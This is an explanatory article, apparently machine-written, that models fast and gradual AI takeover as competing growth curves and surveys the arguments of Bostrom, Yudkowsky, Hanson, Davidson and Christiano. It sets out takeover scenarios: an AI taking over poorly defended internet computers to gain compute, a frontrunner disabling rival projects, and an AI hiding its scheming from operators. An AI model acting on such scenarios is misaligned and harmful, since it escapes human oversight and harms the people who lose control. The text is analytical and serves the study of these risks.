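# Fast and slow AI takeover: comparing the growth of an AI's power with that of its rivals

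## How comparing two growth rates separates fast from gradual takeover

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which an artificial intelligence system, or a group of people who command one, gains control that its rivals cannot reverse. In older accounts, this happens suddenly, when AI systems become very capable in a short time and seize control. Newer accounts describe a gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society's main systems as AI overtakes human experts in one field after another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual accounts, describes this contrast.

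Much of the disagreement over fast and gradual takeover is about growth. An AI that keeps gaining power faster than everyone else will eventually hold most of it, while an AI that gains power no faster than everyone else will not increase its share, however capable it becomes. A natural first step is to plot the AI's power and its rival's over time and see how the gap changes. This takes only a little arithmetic and helps make some distinctions that the words "fast" and "slow" tend to blur.

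### Power, rivals and two kinds of speed

The model treats power, an actor's ability to get its way against others, as a single number. Power can't be measured directly, so people who apply the model use a proxy, usually economic output, computing capacity or AI capability. The leader is the actor with more power, the follower is the rival with less, and the power ratio is the leader's power divided by the follower's at the same time.

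The rival can be almost anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats one country as the leader and all other countries as the follower, then asks the same question about a trading bloc and a single company. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a title that uses slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, the rival is all of humanity. One reason the paper gives for expecting AI to take over key decisions is that human cognitive power, even with the help of technology, grows far more slowly than AI capability.

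Whether an AI's growth amounts to a takeover can depend on which rival it is compared with. Suppose two AI companies each double their power every year, one of them 1.4 times as strong as the other, while everyone else's power stands still. The ratio between the companies is still 1.4 ten years later. But if the two together start with 1 percent of all power, they hold half of it after 6.6 years. Humans can therefore lose control in a multipolar outcome, where several actors hold each other in check, as well as in a unipolar one, where a single actor dominates, even if the balance among the AIs is stable. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds in a note that a lasting balance among competing AIs would also be bad for human empowerment.

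Takeoff is the period in which AI rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoffs are called fast or slow according to how much calendar time they take, but writers draw the lines in different places. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts minutes to days as fast, months to years as moderate, and decades to centuries as slow, as summarised in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count days to months as fast and years or decades as slow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that takeoff would last 18 months if developers go at full speed. This is the time from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists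 in every domain. It is moderate in Bostrom's terms but falls between Cotton-Barratt and Ord's two categories, so giving the number is usually better than giving the label.

The speed of takeover, as distinct from takeoff, is how quickly an actor goes from a modest share of power to control that its rivals cannot reverse. It depends on how fast the actor grows relative to those rivals. If two AIs each doubled in power every month, takeoff would be very fast, but the ratio between them would stay the same. An AI-run economy that outgrew its rival by a few percentage points a year could dominate after some decades, without a sudden jump in any month.

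The economist Robin Hanson made this distinction in a long-running debate over whether one AI project could overtake the world. "The issue is the relative rate of growth of one AI system," he wrote, compared with the entire rest of the world at that time. He did not dispute that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that quotes him, compares the main positions on four points, two of which bear on this distinction. The first is whether they include an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. The second is whether a single project gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects the explosion without the advantage, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has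 described a path that includes both, with no sudden jump in AI development.

### When one side grows faster

Suppose the leader's power grows at a constant proportional rate *a* and the follower's at a constant proportional rate *b*. Both then grow exponentially, so each has a fixed doubling time. Writing exp for the exponential function, and A and B for the starting amounts:

leader's power = A · exp(at)

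follower's power = B · exp(bt)

power ratio = (A/B) · exp(dt), where d = a − b

The difference *d* is the growth-rate gap. Growth common to both sides cancels when one side's power is divided by the other's, so the ratio depends on their growth rates only through *d*. Rates of 0.13 and 0.03 a year give the same path for the ratio as rates of 2.10 and 2.00, although in the second case both sides' power multiplies more than sevenfold each year.

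Here, "leader" means the actor with the higher growth rate, even if it has less power than its rivals. The name is slightly awkward because the interesting case is often a leader that starts small, such as an AI with 1 percent of all power.

It is easier to picture the result as a share. Let *s* be the leader's power as a fraction of the two sides' combined power. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019), which applies growth equations to models of economies and societies, gives the general rule, known in biology as the Fisher-Eigen equation: an actor's share grows at a proportional rate equal to its own growth rate minus the average growth rate of the whole group, with larger actors counting for more in the average. With two actors that average is a·s + b·(1 − s). Subtracting it from *a* leaves d·(1 − s), and so

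ds/dt = d · s(1 − s)

The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve. The share grows slowly while it is small, fastest at 50 percent, where it gains d/4 a year, and then more slowly as it nears 100 percent.

The same rule implies that, with more than two actors, one can outgrow the average for a while without ending up dominant. The 2019 paper plots five actors with growth rates of 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2. If they start with equal power, the average growth rate is 0.15, and the actor growing at 0.175 gains share. But the fastest actor also gains share, which raises the average towards 0.2. Once the average passes 0.175, the second-fastest actor starts to lose share, even though its own power is still growing at the same rate.

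The duration of a takeover of this kind follows from the odds s/(1 − s), which equal the ratio of the AI's power to its rivals' and so grow as exp(dt). The odds are 1 to 99 at a share of 1 percent and even at 50 percent. Going from 1 to 50 percent therefore multiplies the odds by 99, which takes a time of ln(99)/d, or about 4.6/d. Going from 50 to 99 percent takes just as long.

| Growth-rate gap | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 99% |
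|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 46 years | 92 years |
| 1 a year | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 8.3 a year (the AI doubles monthly, its rival stands still) | 6.6 months | 13.3 months |

All three rows follow the same curve on different time scales. In this model, a fast takeover and a gradual one differ only in the size of *d*, and no threshold separates them. The 50 percent mark is an arbitrary endpoint chosen for convenience, since an actor might need much more or much less than half of all power to take control.

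Even the slowest takeover in the table can look abrupt to people living through it. At a gap of 0.1 a year, the AI's share reaches only 9 percent in the first 23 of the 46 years, then rises to 50 percent in the remaining 23. Someone who expected the share to grow in a straight line would badly underestimate it in the later decades, even though neither growth rate had changed.

Epidemiologists routinely use this curve because new variants of a virus displace old ones in the same way. *Investigating the cause of a 2021 winter wave of COVID-19*, a study of a border region in eastern Germany, models a variant's share of sequenced cases as a logistic function and estimates its growth advantage from the curve, where zero means equal growth. In *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Major Genetic Lineages in Moscow*, the Omicron variant took 38 days to pass half of all sequences and the Delta variant took 75.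 Omicron's logistic growth rate was 1.8 times Delta's, so from equal starting shares Delta should have taken 1.8 times as long. It actually took just under twice as long. The two ratios can differ because the days are counted from first detection, when a variant may already have been spreading for some time. Alpha, for example, already made up about a sixth of sequences at the start of its recorded spread.

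The variants show that shares can follow this equation, at least over a few months with a stable advantage, but they are not evidence that an AI would have such an advantage. The slower the takeover, the more the model depends on that assumption. A gap that produces a takeover in seven months has to last seven months, while a gap of 0.1 has to last 46 years, through wars, recessions, new laws and competitors' inventions. *Why do we need social singularity?* makes a related criticism of the gradual scenarios, that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

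### When both sides follow the same curve

Two AI developers with similar chips and methods have no obvious reason to grow at different rates forever. One of them may just have started earlier. In this version of the model, both follow the same growth curve, with the leader a constant time *L* ahead. *L* is the clock-time lead, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level.

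That leaves open whether the ratio rises or falls. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a correction to his own earlier argument (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), compares the situation to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one entered three seconds before the other, it is still three seconds ahead on the highway, but the distance between them has grown. Suppose each car accelerates at two metres per second squared. Six seconds after the first car sets off, it has covered 36 metres and the second car 9, a gap of 27 metres and a ratio of four. After twelve seconds, the distances are 144 and 81 metres, so the gap has widened to 63 metres while the ratio has fallen to 1.8. The lead is therefore constant in seconds, growing in metres and shrinking as a ratio.

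Which of these matters for takeover is a real question. The model uses the ratio, and what the ratio does depends on the shape of the shared curve. A single equation covers the main shapes:

dP/dt = k · P^(1+e)

In the equation dP/dt = k·P^(1 + e), *P* is power, *k* is a constant and *e* is an exponent (not the number 2.718) for how strongly power feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by *P* gives the proportional growth rate, k·P^e. If *e* is zero, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *e* is above zero, the rate rises with power, so each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is superexponential. If *e* is below zero, the rate falls as power rises, and growth is slower than exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper on the mathematics of AI that improves AI, starts from the same equation with *r* in place of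 1 + e.

Solving the equation for the leader, and then again for a follower a time *L* behind, gives the power ratio in each case.

| Shape of growth | Leader's power at time t | Power ratio | As time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e = 0 (growth rate g = k) | P₀ · exp(gt) | exp(gL) | stays fixed |
| Hyperbolic, e > 0 | [e·k·(T − t)]^(−1/e) | [1 + L/(T − t)]^(1/e) | grows without limit as t nears T |
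| Slower than exponential, e < 0 (with m = −e) | [m·k·t]^(1/m), counting t from zero power | [t/(t − L)]^(1/m) | falls towards 1 |

When two rivals grow exponentially at the same rate, the one with a head start stays ahead by the same multiple. Forethought's example is national output. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will always be eight times the size. That difference in size is equivalent to a head start of about 90 years, because output has doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history and a factor of eight is three doublings. Britain would reach America's present output after those 90 years, but America's output would by then be eight times larger again.

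For AI, leads are shorter and power may double much faster. A six-month lead gives the leader 1.4 times its rival's power if power doubles every year, 4 times if it doubles every three months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Takeoff speed therefore affects takeover by determining how large a power advantage a given lead in time provides. Under exponential growth this ratio stays constant, so if it isn't large enough for takeover at the start, it never will be.

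Under hyperbolic growth, however, the ratio of the leader's power to the follower's rises over time. The leader's curve goes to infinity at a finite date, *T* in the table, and the follower's does so a time *L* later. Take *e* = 1 and a six-month lead. Two years before *T*, when the leader's power is doubling in a year, the ratio is only 1.25. Six months before *T* it is 2, a month before it is 7, and a week before it is 27. At *T* itself, the follower has the power the leader had six months earlier, which is negligible compared with the leader's power by then. Forethought runs the same kind of equation for whole economies, with no trade or copying between them, and the largest economy ends up with nearly all of world output. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the idea to AI developers and lists, among the dangers of self-improving AI, that it would widen the gap between a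 leading system and a rival a few months behind.

These models can be useful even if power never becomes infinite. According to the 2026 paper, probably nobody working on them believes it will, and the finite date is a sign that the equation must stop fitting some time before then. The paper also shows that growth can be superexponential without such a date. If *P* grows at a rate proportional to *P*·log(*P*), which is slightly faster than exponential growth, power rises as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every moment. The head-start ratio still grows without limit, but it doesn't become infinite at a finite date.

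When growth is slower than exponential, the relative advantage from a head start shrinks over time, even though the leader may keep adding more power each year than the follower does. The cars are an example, since distance under constant acceleration grows as the square of time, which corresponds to an *e* of −1/2.

Chemists and biologists encountered these cases long before anyone applied them to AI. *The monetary growth order* (2012) reviews work by the biologist Eörs Szathmáry on molecules that copy themselves and compete for the same food supply. If they multiply according to a square-root law (*e* = −1/2 again), two kinds coexist indefinitely, with the more efficient one more plentiful. Under exponential growth, the more efficient kind displaces the other. Under hyperbolic growth, the outcome depends on how much of each there was at the start, so an early arrival can shut out a more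 efficient competitor. The mathematics is not identical to that of the two curves above, which share no resource, but the lesson about head starts is much the same.

For any shape of growth, the power ratio equals two raised to the number of times the leader's power has doubled within its lead time. A lead worth half a doubling gives a ratio of 1.4, and a lead worth six doublings gives 64. For a six-month lead to become a hundredfold advantage, the leader must fit 6.6 doublings into the last six months, an average of one every four weeks. Superexponential growth helps the leader only because it eventually fits that many doublings into the lead time. If growth stops accelerating before then, the ratio stops rising too.

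This matters because a real curve might change shape. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it plausible that AI capability would grow exponentially at human research speed, then at a rising rate, then exponentially again at the faster machine speed, and finally plateau. If the doubling time falls from a year to a month and the leader stays six months ahead throughout, the ratio of its capability to its rival's starts at 1.4, climbs to 64 during the machine-speed phase, and falls to 1 as both reach the same ceiling. The leader's advantage would be temporary, and whether it ended in takeover would depend on what the leader did while it lasted.

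### What the two curves leave out

The comparison so far treats power as a single number, but that number depends on how one measures power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. If a follower took the same path some time later, the ratio between its odds and the leader's would stay constant, while the ratio between their Elo ratings would slowly approach one, even though their play would be the same. The follower's delay in time is the same on either scale, but it doesn't measure how much the lead would matter in a conflict. Each side might also be ahead in something different, such as output, computing capacity or persuasive skill.

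The curves also do not affect each other. In reality they would, mostly through diffusion, which is the spread of the leader's advances to its rivals through trade, publication, copying, staff moves or theft. A follower that can copy may advance faster than the leader did at the same stage, so neither the gap in growth rates nor the lead in clock time may stay constant. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to leave several actors competing for roughly this reason, because commercial developers would license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to improve their alternatives. A leader might also hold back its rivals by buying up the chips they needed.

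The comparison also assumes that neither side acts against the other. The follower does not bomb a data centre, impose an embargo or propose a treaty, even as its share falls from 99 percent to 1. The leader does not strike early, while its advantage is at its peak. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention to isolate the economics. That is reasonable for its purpose, but it means that a curve reaching 99 percent shows what happens if nobody intervenes. Developers might also choose to slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* models that choice, with companies cutting the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable, or pausing altogether.

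Comparing the two curves therefore reduces the dispute over fast and gradual takeover to three questions that can't be settled by calculation alone. Does an AI grow faster as it gains power, so that a head start increases the ratio of its power to its rivals'? How quickly do rivals catch up once they can copy, buy or steal what the leader has? And how large a lead does takeover require, given that a rival who sees it coming may act first?

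## The case that a small lead becomes total

If an AI's growth speeds up as the AI improves, a short head start could become an overwhelming advantage. Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asks how quickly an AI could go from human ability to something far beyond it, and whether one project could get so far ahead during that time that nobody could stop it.

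### What sets the speed of takeoff

Bostrom pictures the capability of the most advanced AI as a curve that rises through several levels. Takeoff starts when the AI matches an ordinary adult with access to current books and computers. Later the AI matches all of humanity combined, and takeoff ends when it far exceeds that, a level he calls strong superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, notes that he probably meant the curve's shape as an example rather than a prediction.

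Bostrom considers the length of takeoff important because it determines how people could respond. A fast takeoff would leave no time to deliberate, so the outcome would depend on precautions already in place. In a moderate takeoff, governments could use their existing laws and agencies but would struggle to create new ones. A slow takeoff would give people time to negotiate treaties and try one approach after another. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is the least likely, though he doesn't rule it out.

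His reasons start from a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If it is high, even excellent engineers can make the system only a little better. The equation has no agreed units and can't predict a date, but it implies that takeoff will be fast if the system is easy to improve, or if the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

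Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low once AI reaches human level. The last obstacle might be a single missing insight, and finding it could carry the AI well past human ability in one step. An AI that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at machine speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Once the software works, its developers can also buy more computers and run more copies.

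The effort could rise steeply too. At first it comes from the project's engineers and from researchers elsewhere, and more join in as the AI looks more promising. But the AI also contributes to its own design, and at some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, it contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, each improvement in the AI adds substantially to the effort behind the next one.

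He illustrates this with an AI whose recalcitrance falls in proportion as its intelligence, *I*, rises. With a constant outside effort *c*, the equation becomes:

before the crossover: dI/dt = c · I

after the crossover: dI/dt = (c + I) · I

Before the crossover, growth is exponential, and Bostrom chooses *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the AI's own effort equals the outside effort, so total effort is double the outside effort. The next doubling of capability takes 7.5 months, and the curve goes to infinity 18 months after the crossover. If two projects followed this curve six months apart, the leader would be 1.3 times as capable as its rival at the leader's crossover, 2.3 times as capable 12 months after it, and 8 times as capable 17 months after it.

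The ratio between the two projects keeps growing only if recalcitrance keeps falling. If recalcitrance stayed constant, growth after the crossover would approach an ordinary exponential, and the ratio would level off. The AI's work on itself can therefore make a small lead total only if that work also gets easier or the doublings come very quickly.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* doubted that improvement would be as easy as Bostrom suggests. An AI that can read quickly should have read most of the internet before it reached human ability, and if extra hardware were cheap and useful, its developers should already have bought it. Language models support the first point, since developers trained them on much of the public internet years before the models could do expert work. One commenter also objected that successful projects regularly attract more effort without outgrowing the rest of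 the world. Bostrom's argument depends on either the increase in effort or the AI's capability at the crossover being unusual, but he does not estimate either one.

### How a six-month lead could be decisive

Katja Grace (2014) explains in her guide *Superintelligence 7* that a faster takeoff would leave a bigger gap between the first project and the second. If takeoff lasted only days, the first project would almost certainly finish before another began, but if it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

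Bostrom looks at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union to judge what leads are realistic. The second country lagged the first by between one month, for human spaceflight, and 60 months, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. With a lead in that range, an AI project might or might not finish a takeoff of about a year before its nearest rival starts one.

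Two projects in takeoff at the same time might not keep each other in check, as an example from Bostrom shows. In his example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The frontrunner is six months ahead, so it reaches strong superintelligence three months before the other project reaches the crossover.

| Month | Frontrunner | Rival |
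|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches human level | Six months short of human level |
| 6 | Three months short of the crossover | Reaches human level |
| 9 | Reaches the crossover | Six months short of the crossover |
| 12 | Reaches strong superintelligence | Three months short of the crossover |
| 15 | Has had three months to act | Would reach the crossover |
| 18 | Has had six months to act | Would reach strong superintelligence |

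At month 12, half the time of the rival's takeoff has passed, but the rival still depends mostly on outside engineers. The frontrunner, with a decisive strategic advantage, could disable the rival project before it reached the crossover.

The frontrunner wins in this example because its six-month lead is longer than the three months between the crossover and the finish. With a two-month lead, the rival would be ten months into its takeoff when the frontrunner finished, and a month past the crossover. The frontrunner might still win, depending on how much it gained in its last two months. The outcome therefore depends on how long the lead is compared with the steepest part of the curve. A year-long takeoff can produce a single winner if most of the growth comes at the end.

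Bostrom expects the winner to form what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The agency could be an AI, a dictatorship or even a democracy. An AI may keep a lead more easily than a human organisation, because it has no unhappy employees for rivals to hire or bribe. In Grace's summary of his argument, an AI would also be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a singleton.

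Grace cautions that copies of one program might be more productive than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different people ran the copies for different purposes. New technologies usually spread this way. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go further and argue that the length of takeoff doesn't determine whether one AI wins.

### Whether one project could outrun the world

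In Bostrom's example, the frontrunner has to beat the next project. Hanson objected that it would have to outgrow the rest of the world combined, and he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the debate, most of the exchange took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the two debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. "FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI's sudden rise to superintelligence.

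Yudkowsky's case rests on a difference between human progress and AI self-improvement. People use better tools to make still better tools, but their brains stay much the same, whereas an AI that redesigns AI changes the designer itself. In *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of collecting it, which turns steady growth into exponential growth. Once an AI does its own research, he expects its progress either to peter out, because each improvement yields too little further improvement, or to take off abruptly. He considers a smooth takeoff very unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

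The range of smooth takeoffs is wider than this suggests, though, so Yudkowsky's argument requires the feedback to be strong as well as positive. If the exponent *e* in the growth equation dP/dt = k·P^(1+e) is 0.05, P still reaches infinity in a finite time, but each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. Even after ten doublings, the doubling time has fallen by less than a third.

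Yudkowsky gives an example of strong feedback in a follow-up post. Suppose the engineers who design computer chips are software running on those chips, and chip speed doubles after every 18 months of the engineers' working time. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then work twice as fast, so the next takes nine calendar months and the one after that four and a half. Chip speed would become infinite after 36 months if physics allowed it. He calls the scenario unrealistic and thinks it leaves out the interesting part, since it makes minds faster but not better.

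A project might also speed up suddenly by acquiring much more computing power. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns enough to rent a very large number of machines. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, but it can apply every later improvement to all of that hardware. He compares the AI to a pile of uranium, in which the same reactions die out or start a chain reaction depending on how much uranium there is.

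Yudkowsky argues in a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), that very little of humanity's brainpower goes into the relevant research. Most people are not scientists, and most scientists work on something else. Those who do the research need sleep and years of schooling, and they can pass on ideas only through speech and writing, whereas a project could copy a trained AI. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match humanity's effort in this research.

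One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game between the world champion Garry Kasparov and a team of more than fifty thousand people who voted on their moves. The team played far better than its strongest individual members could have, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky points out in a note that Kasparov was reading the team's online discussion during the game, which makes his win much weaker evidence that large groups combine their abilities poorly.

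Yudkowsky thinks the spread of knowledge across borders stops the leading country from pulling further and further ahead, even if having knowledge makes it easier to produce more. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3 percent, because China could easily adopt what others had discovered. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, did pull far ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Whether one AI project could race ahead alone thus depends on how easily its rivals can acquire its advances.

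At one extreme, Yudkowsky describes a takeoff confined to a single project. In his scenario, the few leading projects keep their research secret, and their AIs are too different to use one another's improvements. The first AI to start improving itself rapidly does so through an algorithm that nobody else has, and its abilities rise most steeply near the end. A seven-day lead could then become a technological gulf, allowing the AI to shut down any competitor it chose. Capability would have to double about once a day for a seven-day lead to give a hundredfold advantage.

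At the other extreme, many similar AIs sell each other their improvements, and those that fall behind catch up easily. No AI can take off alone because most of its progress comes from the others. But Yudkowsky thinks humans would be left out of this exchange, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Trade among AIs could therefore prevent any one AI from dominating the others while AIs as a group still left humanity behind.

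### How one country could outgrow the rest

A small lead could become total for countries as well as for AI projects. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on superintelligence and national power, predicts that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and that superintelligence will compress decades of military research into a short time. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 study of whether one country could outgrow the world, describes a different route, in which a country gains a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

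His main argument is that AI and robots would remove the limit that population places on the workforce. A country could invest its output in more machine workers, who would produce more output to invest in still more of them. Davidson expects this loop to make growth faster and faster, although he acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. His model of the result, without trade or copying between countries, is a hyperbolic curve:

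Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

*Y₀* is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is the time since then, and *k* is a constant for the strength of the feedback. An economy of size *Y* grows at a proportional rate of k·Y, so an economy twice the size of another has twice the proportional growth rate. As *t* approaches 1/(k·Y₀), the denominator approaches zero and the size of the economy grows without limit.

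Suppose two economies start at 100 and 50, and *k* is 0.0003 a year. The larger one initially grows by 3 percent a year and the smaller by 1.5 percent.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 143 | 59 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 | 92% |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 | 99% |

The leader's curve goes vertical after 33.3 years. By then the follower has only doubled, to 50/(1 − 0.5) = 100. A different *k* would change the date but not this result. Even a follower that started at 90 would have grown only tenfold by then.

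The leader can win without infinite growth. If its economy starts 50 percent larger than its rival's and both grow at today's 3 percent a year, it is about 14 years ahead. Davidson points out that if both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, or a factor of 128. The leader would then produce more than 99 percent of their combined output.

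Davidson then considers several objections, starting with trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy, so the largest trading bloc should pull ahead, and the largest country may not be in it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves and shut it out, they would outgrow it. To win, a country or its bloc must start with more than half of world output. It could then do without trade with the others, or threaten to cut it off to get better terms.

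He thinks the United States might reach that majority by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 percent. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and an eightfold increase would make it 8 to 3, or a little over 70 percent of the total. The same increase would give China two thirds of the total. The analogy is loose because Britain took four centuries and started from a tiny share. Britain's share has also since fallen to about 3 percent, which shows that a lead can be lost.

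A bloc might not need AI to gain a majority of world output. Davidson counts the United States and its allies as already producing more than half. But his rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5 percent, so the bloc would lose its majority if any one of them left.

A second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Computer chips depend on specialised suppliers in many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover everything that the Dutch machine maker ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that the damage might be temporary. If a sudden break cut output to a third everywhere, recovery would take about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubled every year and 11 days if it doubled every week. A country that had more than half of total output before the break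 would still have more than half after it. A country could also decouple gradually, so that its output never fell.

This reply depends on the damage being roughly equal. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output, and its output falls to a third of its previous level while the rest of the world's falls only to two thirds. The leader's share drops to 43 percent, and the other side is on course to outgrow it. A leader that depended on foreign suppliers for its chips and robots would have reason to worry about this.

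The third objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. If people foresaw this, they might prefer that nobody start. He replies that a bloc might take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do, or that its members might use AI to make binding promises not to split. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and if the leader is a single country, its government could stop any part from breaking away.

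Davidson thinks even an AI company, which starts from a much weaker position than a country, might outgrow the world, though he considers it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then have to use it to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and robots, than everyone else before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would need to double its capital every month, since nine doublings give $512 trillion. Davidson expected doubling to take about a year when AI first matched human workers, so the process would take almost nine years. He later judged the company's chances to be better because he now thinks the nine months should start at the end of an intelligence explosion in software, when AI would be far more capable.

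An economic lead might still be temporary, because the leader stops growing as technology approaches its limits and others can then catch up. Davidson separately argues that the leader could make its dominance permanent before then by claiming resources in space, even if each country claimed them only in proportion to its economy. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy and materials, it would keep that share after its rivals had matched its technology.

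To become dominant through space, a country with, say, 60 percent of output would have to be able to seize more than 90 percent of the resources there. Davidson leaves open whether it could. Being first might bring a large advantage, but other countries would have strong reason to resist if they saw what was at stake.

Davidson finds diffusion the strongest objection, because followers could copy what the leader had worked hard to discover. He concludes that the leading country in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort.

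## The case that leads shrink and any takeover is gradual

The opposing case begins with Davidson's main doubt, that followers would copy whatever the leader discovered. Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano both expect AI to speed up growth enormously. But they think thousands of companies, laboratories and governments will produce that growth together, by buying from one another, hiring one another's staff and copying one another's ideas. A project that tried to race ahead alone would have to do without most of this. Humans could still lose control in such a world, but to AI systems in general, and probably over years or decades.

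### A faster industrial revolution

Hanson thinks an AI project could overtake the world only with an advance that is unusually large, improves many abilities at once and stays secret for a long time. Each of these is rare, so an advance with all three should be rarer still. He expects growth to come from the economy as a whole, because every firm depends on tools and ideas that others supply. In his simple model from 2001, output grows by a familiar 4.3 percent a year while machines do only the jobs that suit them best. Once they do most jobs, growth rises to roughly the rate at which computing improves, about 40 percent a year. This shortens the doubling time from 16 years to about two for the whole economy, not just for one project.

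According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, but still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He has described the future he expects as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, so a change that took a century would take one to ten years.

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling would also come before a two-year one. Growth would have to average around 19 percent a year for four years before it reached 100 percent. At 3 percent a year, output takes 23 years to double, so even his "slow" takeoff would transform the economy far faster than people are used to. AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether each past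 doubling of world output had followed another that took no more than four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one of them a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, for which the estimates are very rough.

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already makes growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The best AI would therefore arrive in a world full of other strong AIs, and its owner would have a modest advantage over everyone else.

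Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly than human evolution might suggest. Humans have had far more effect on the world than chimpanzees, despite having similar brains. But evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, he argues, whereas AI developers try to make each system useful.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky objected that an earlier system with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. He knew of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that an AI that could hide only 95 percent of its scheming from its operators would wait, while one that could hide all of it would act. He thinks a small change to chimpanzees' brains opened up a huge range of new abilities, so AI developers might stumble on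 a similar change whatever they are aiming for.

Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker AI would show up in economic output, because regulators and cautious institutions would keep it out of much of the economy. He expects growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone. Christiano's definition has a weakness here, because if superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems may not have time to double world output first, even if they improve smoothly in the laboratory.

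### Why trade closes the gap

A smooth takeoff could still produce a winner if one actor kept growing faster than the rest, but trade makes that harder as the actor gets larger. Suppose an AI company produces 1 unit of output, the rest of the world produces 99, and the two sides split the gains from trade evenly. A deal that gives each side one more unit doubles the company's output and adds about 1 percent to everyone else's. Once each side produces 50 units, the same deal adds 2 percent to both, so the company no longer grows faster than the rest of the world.

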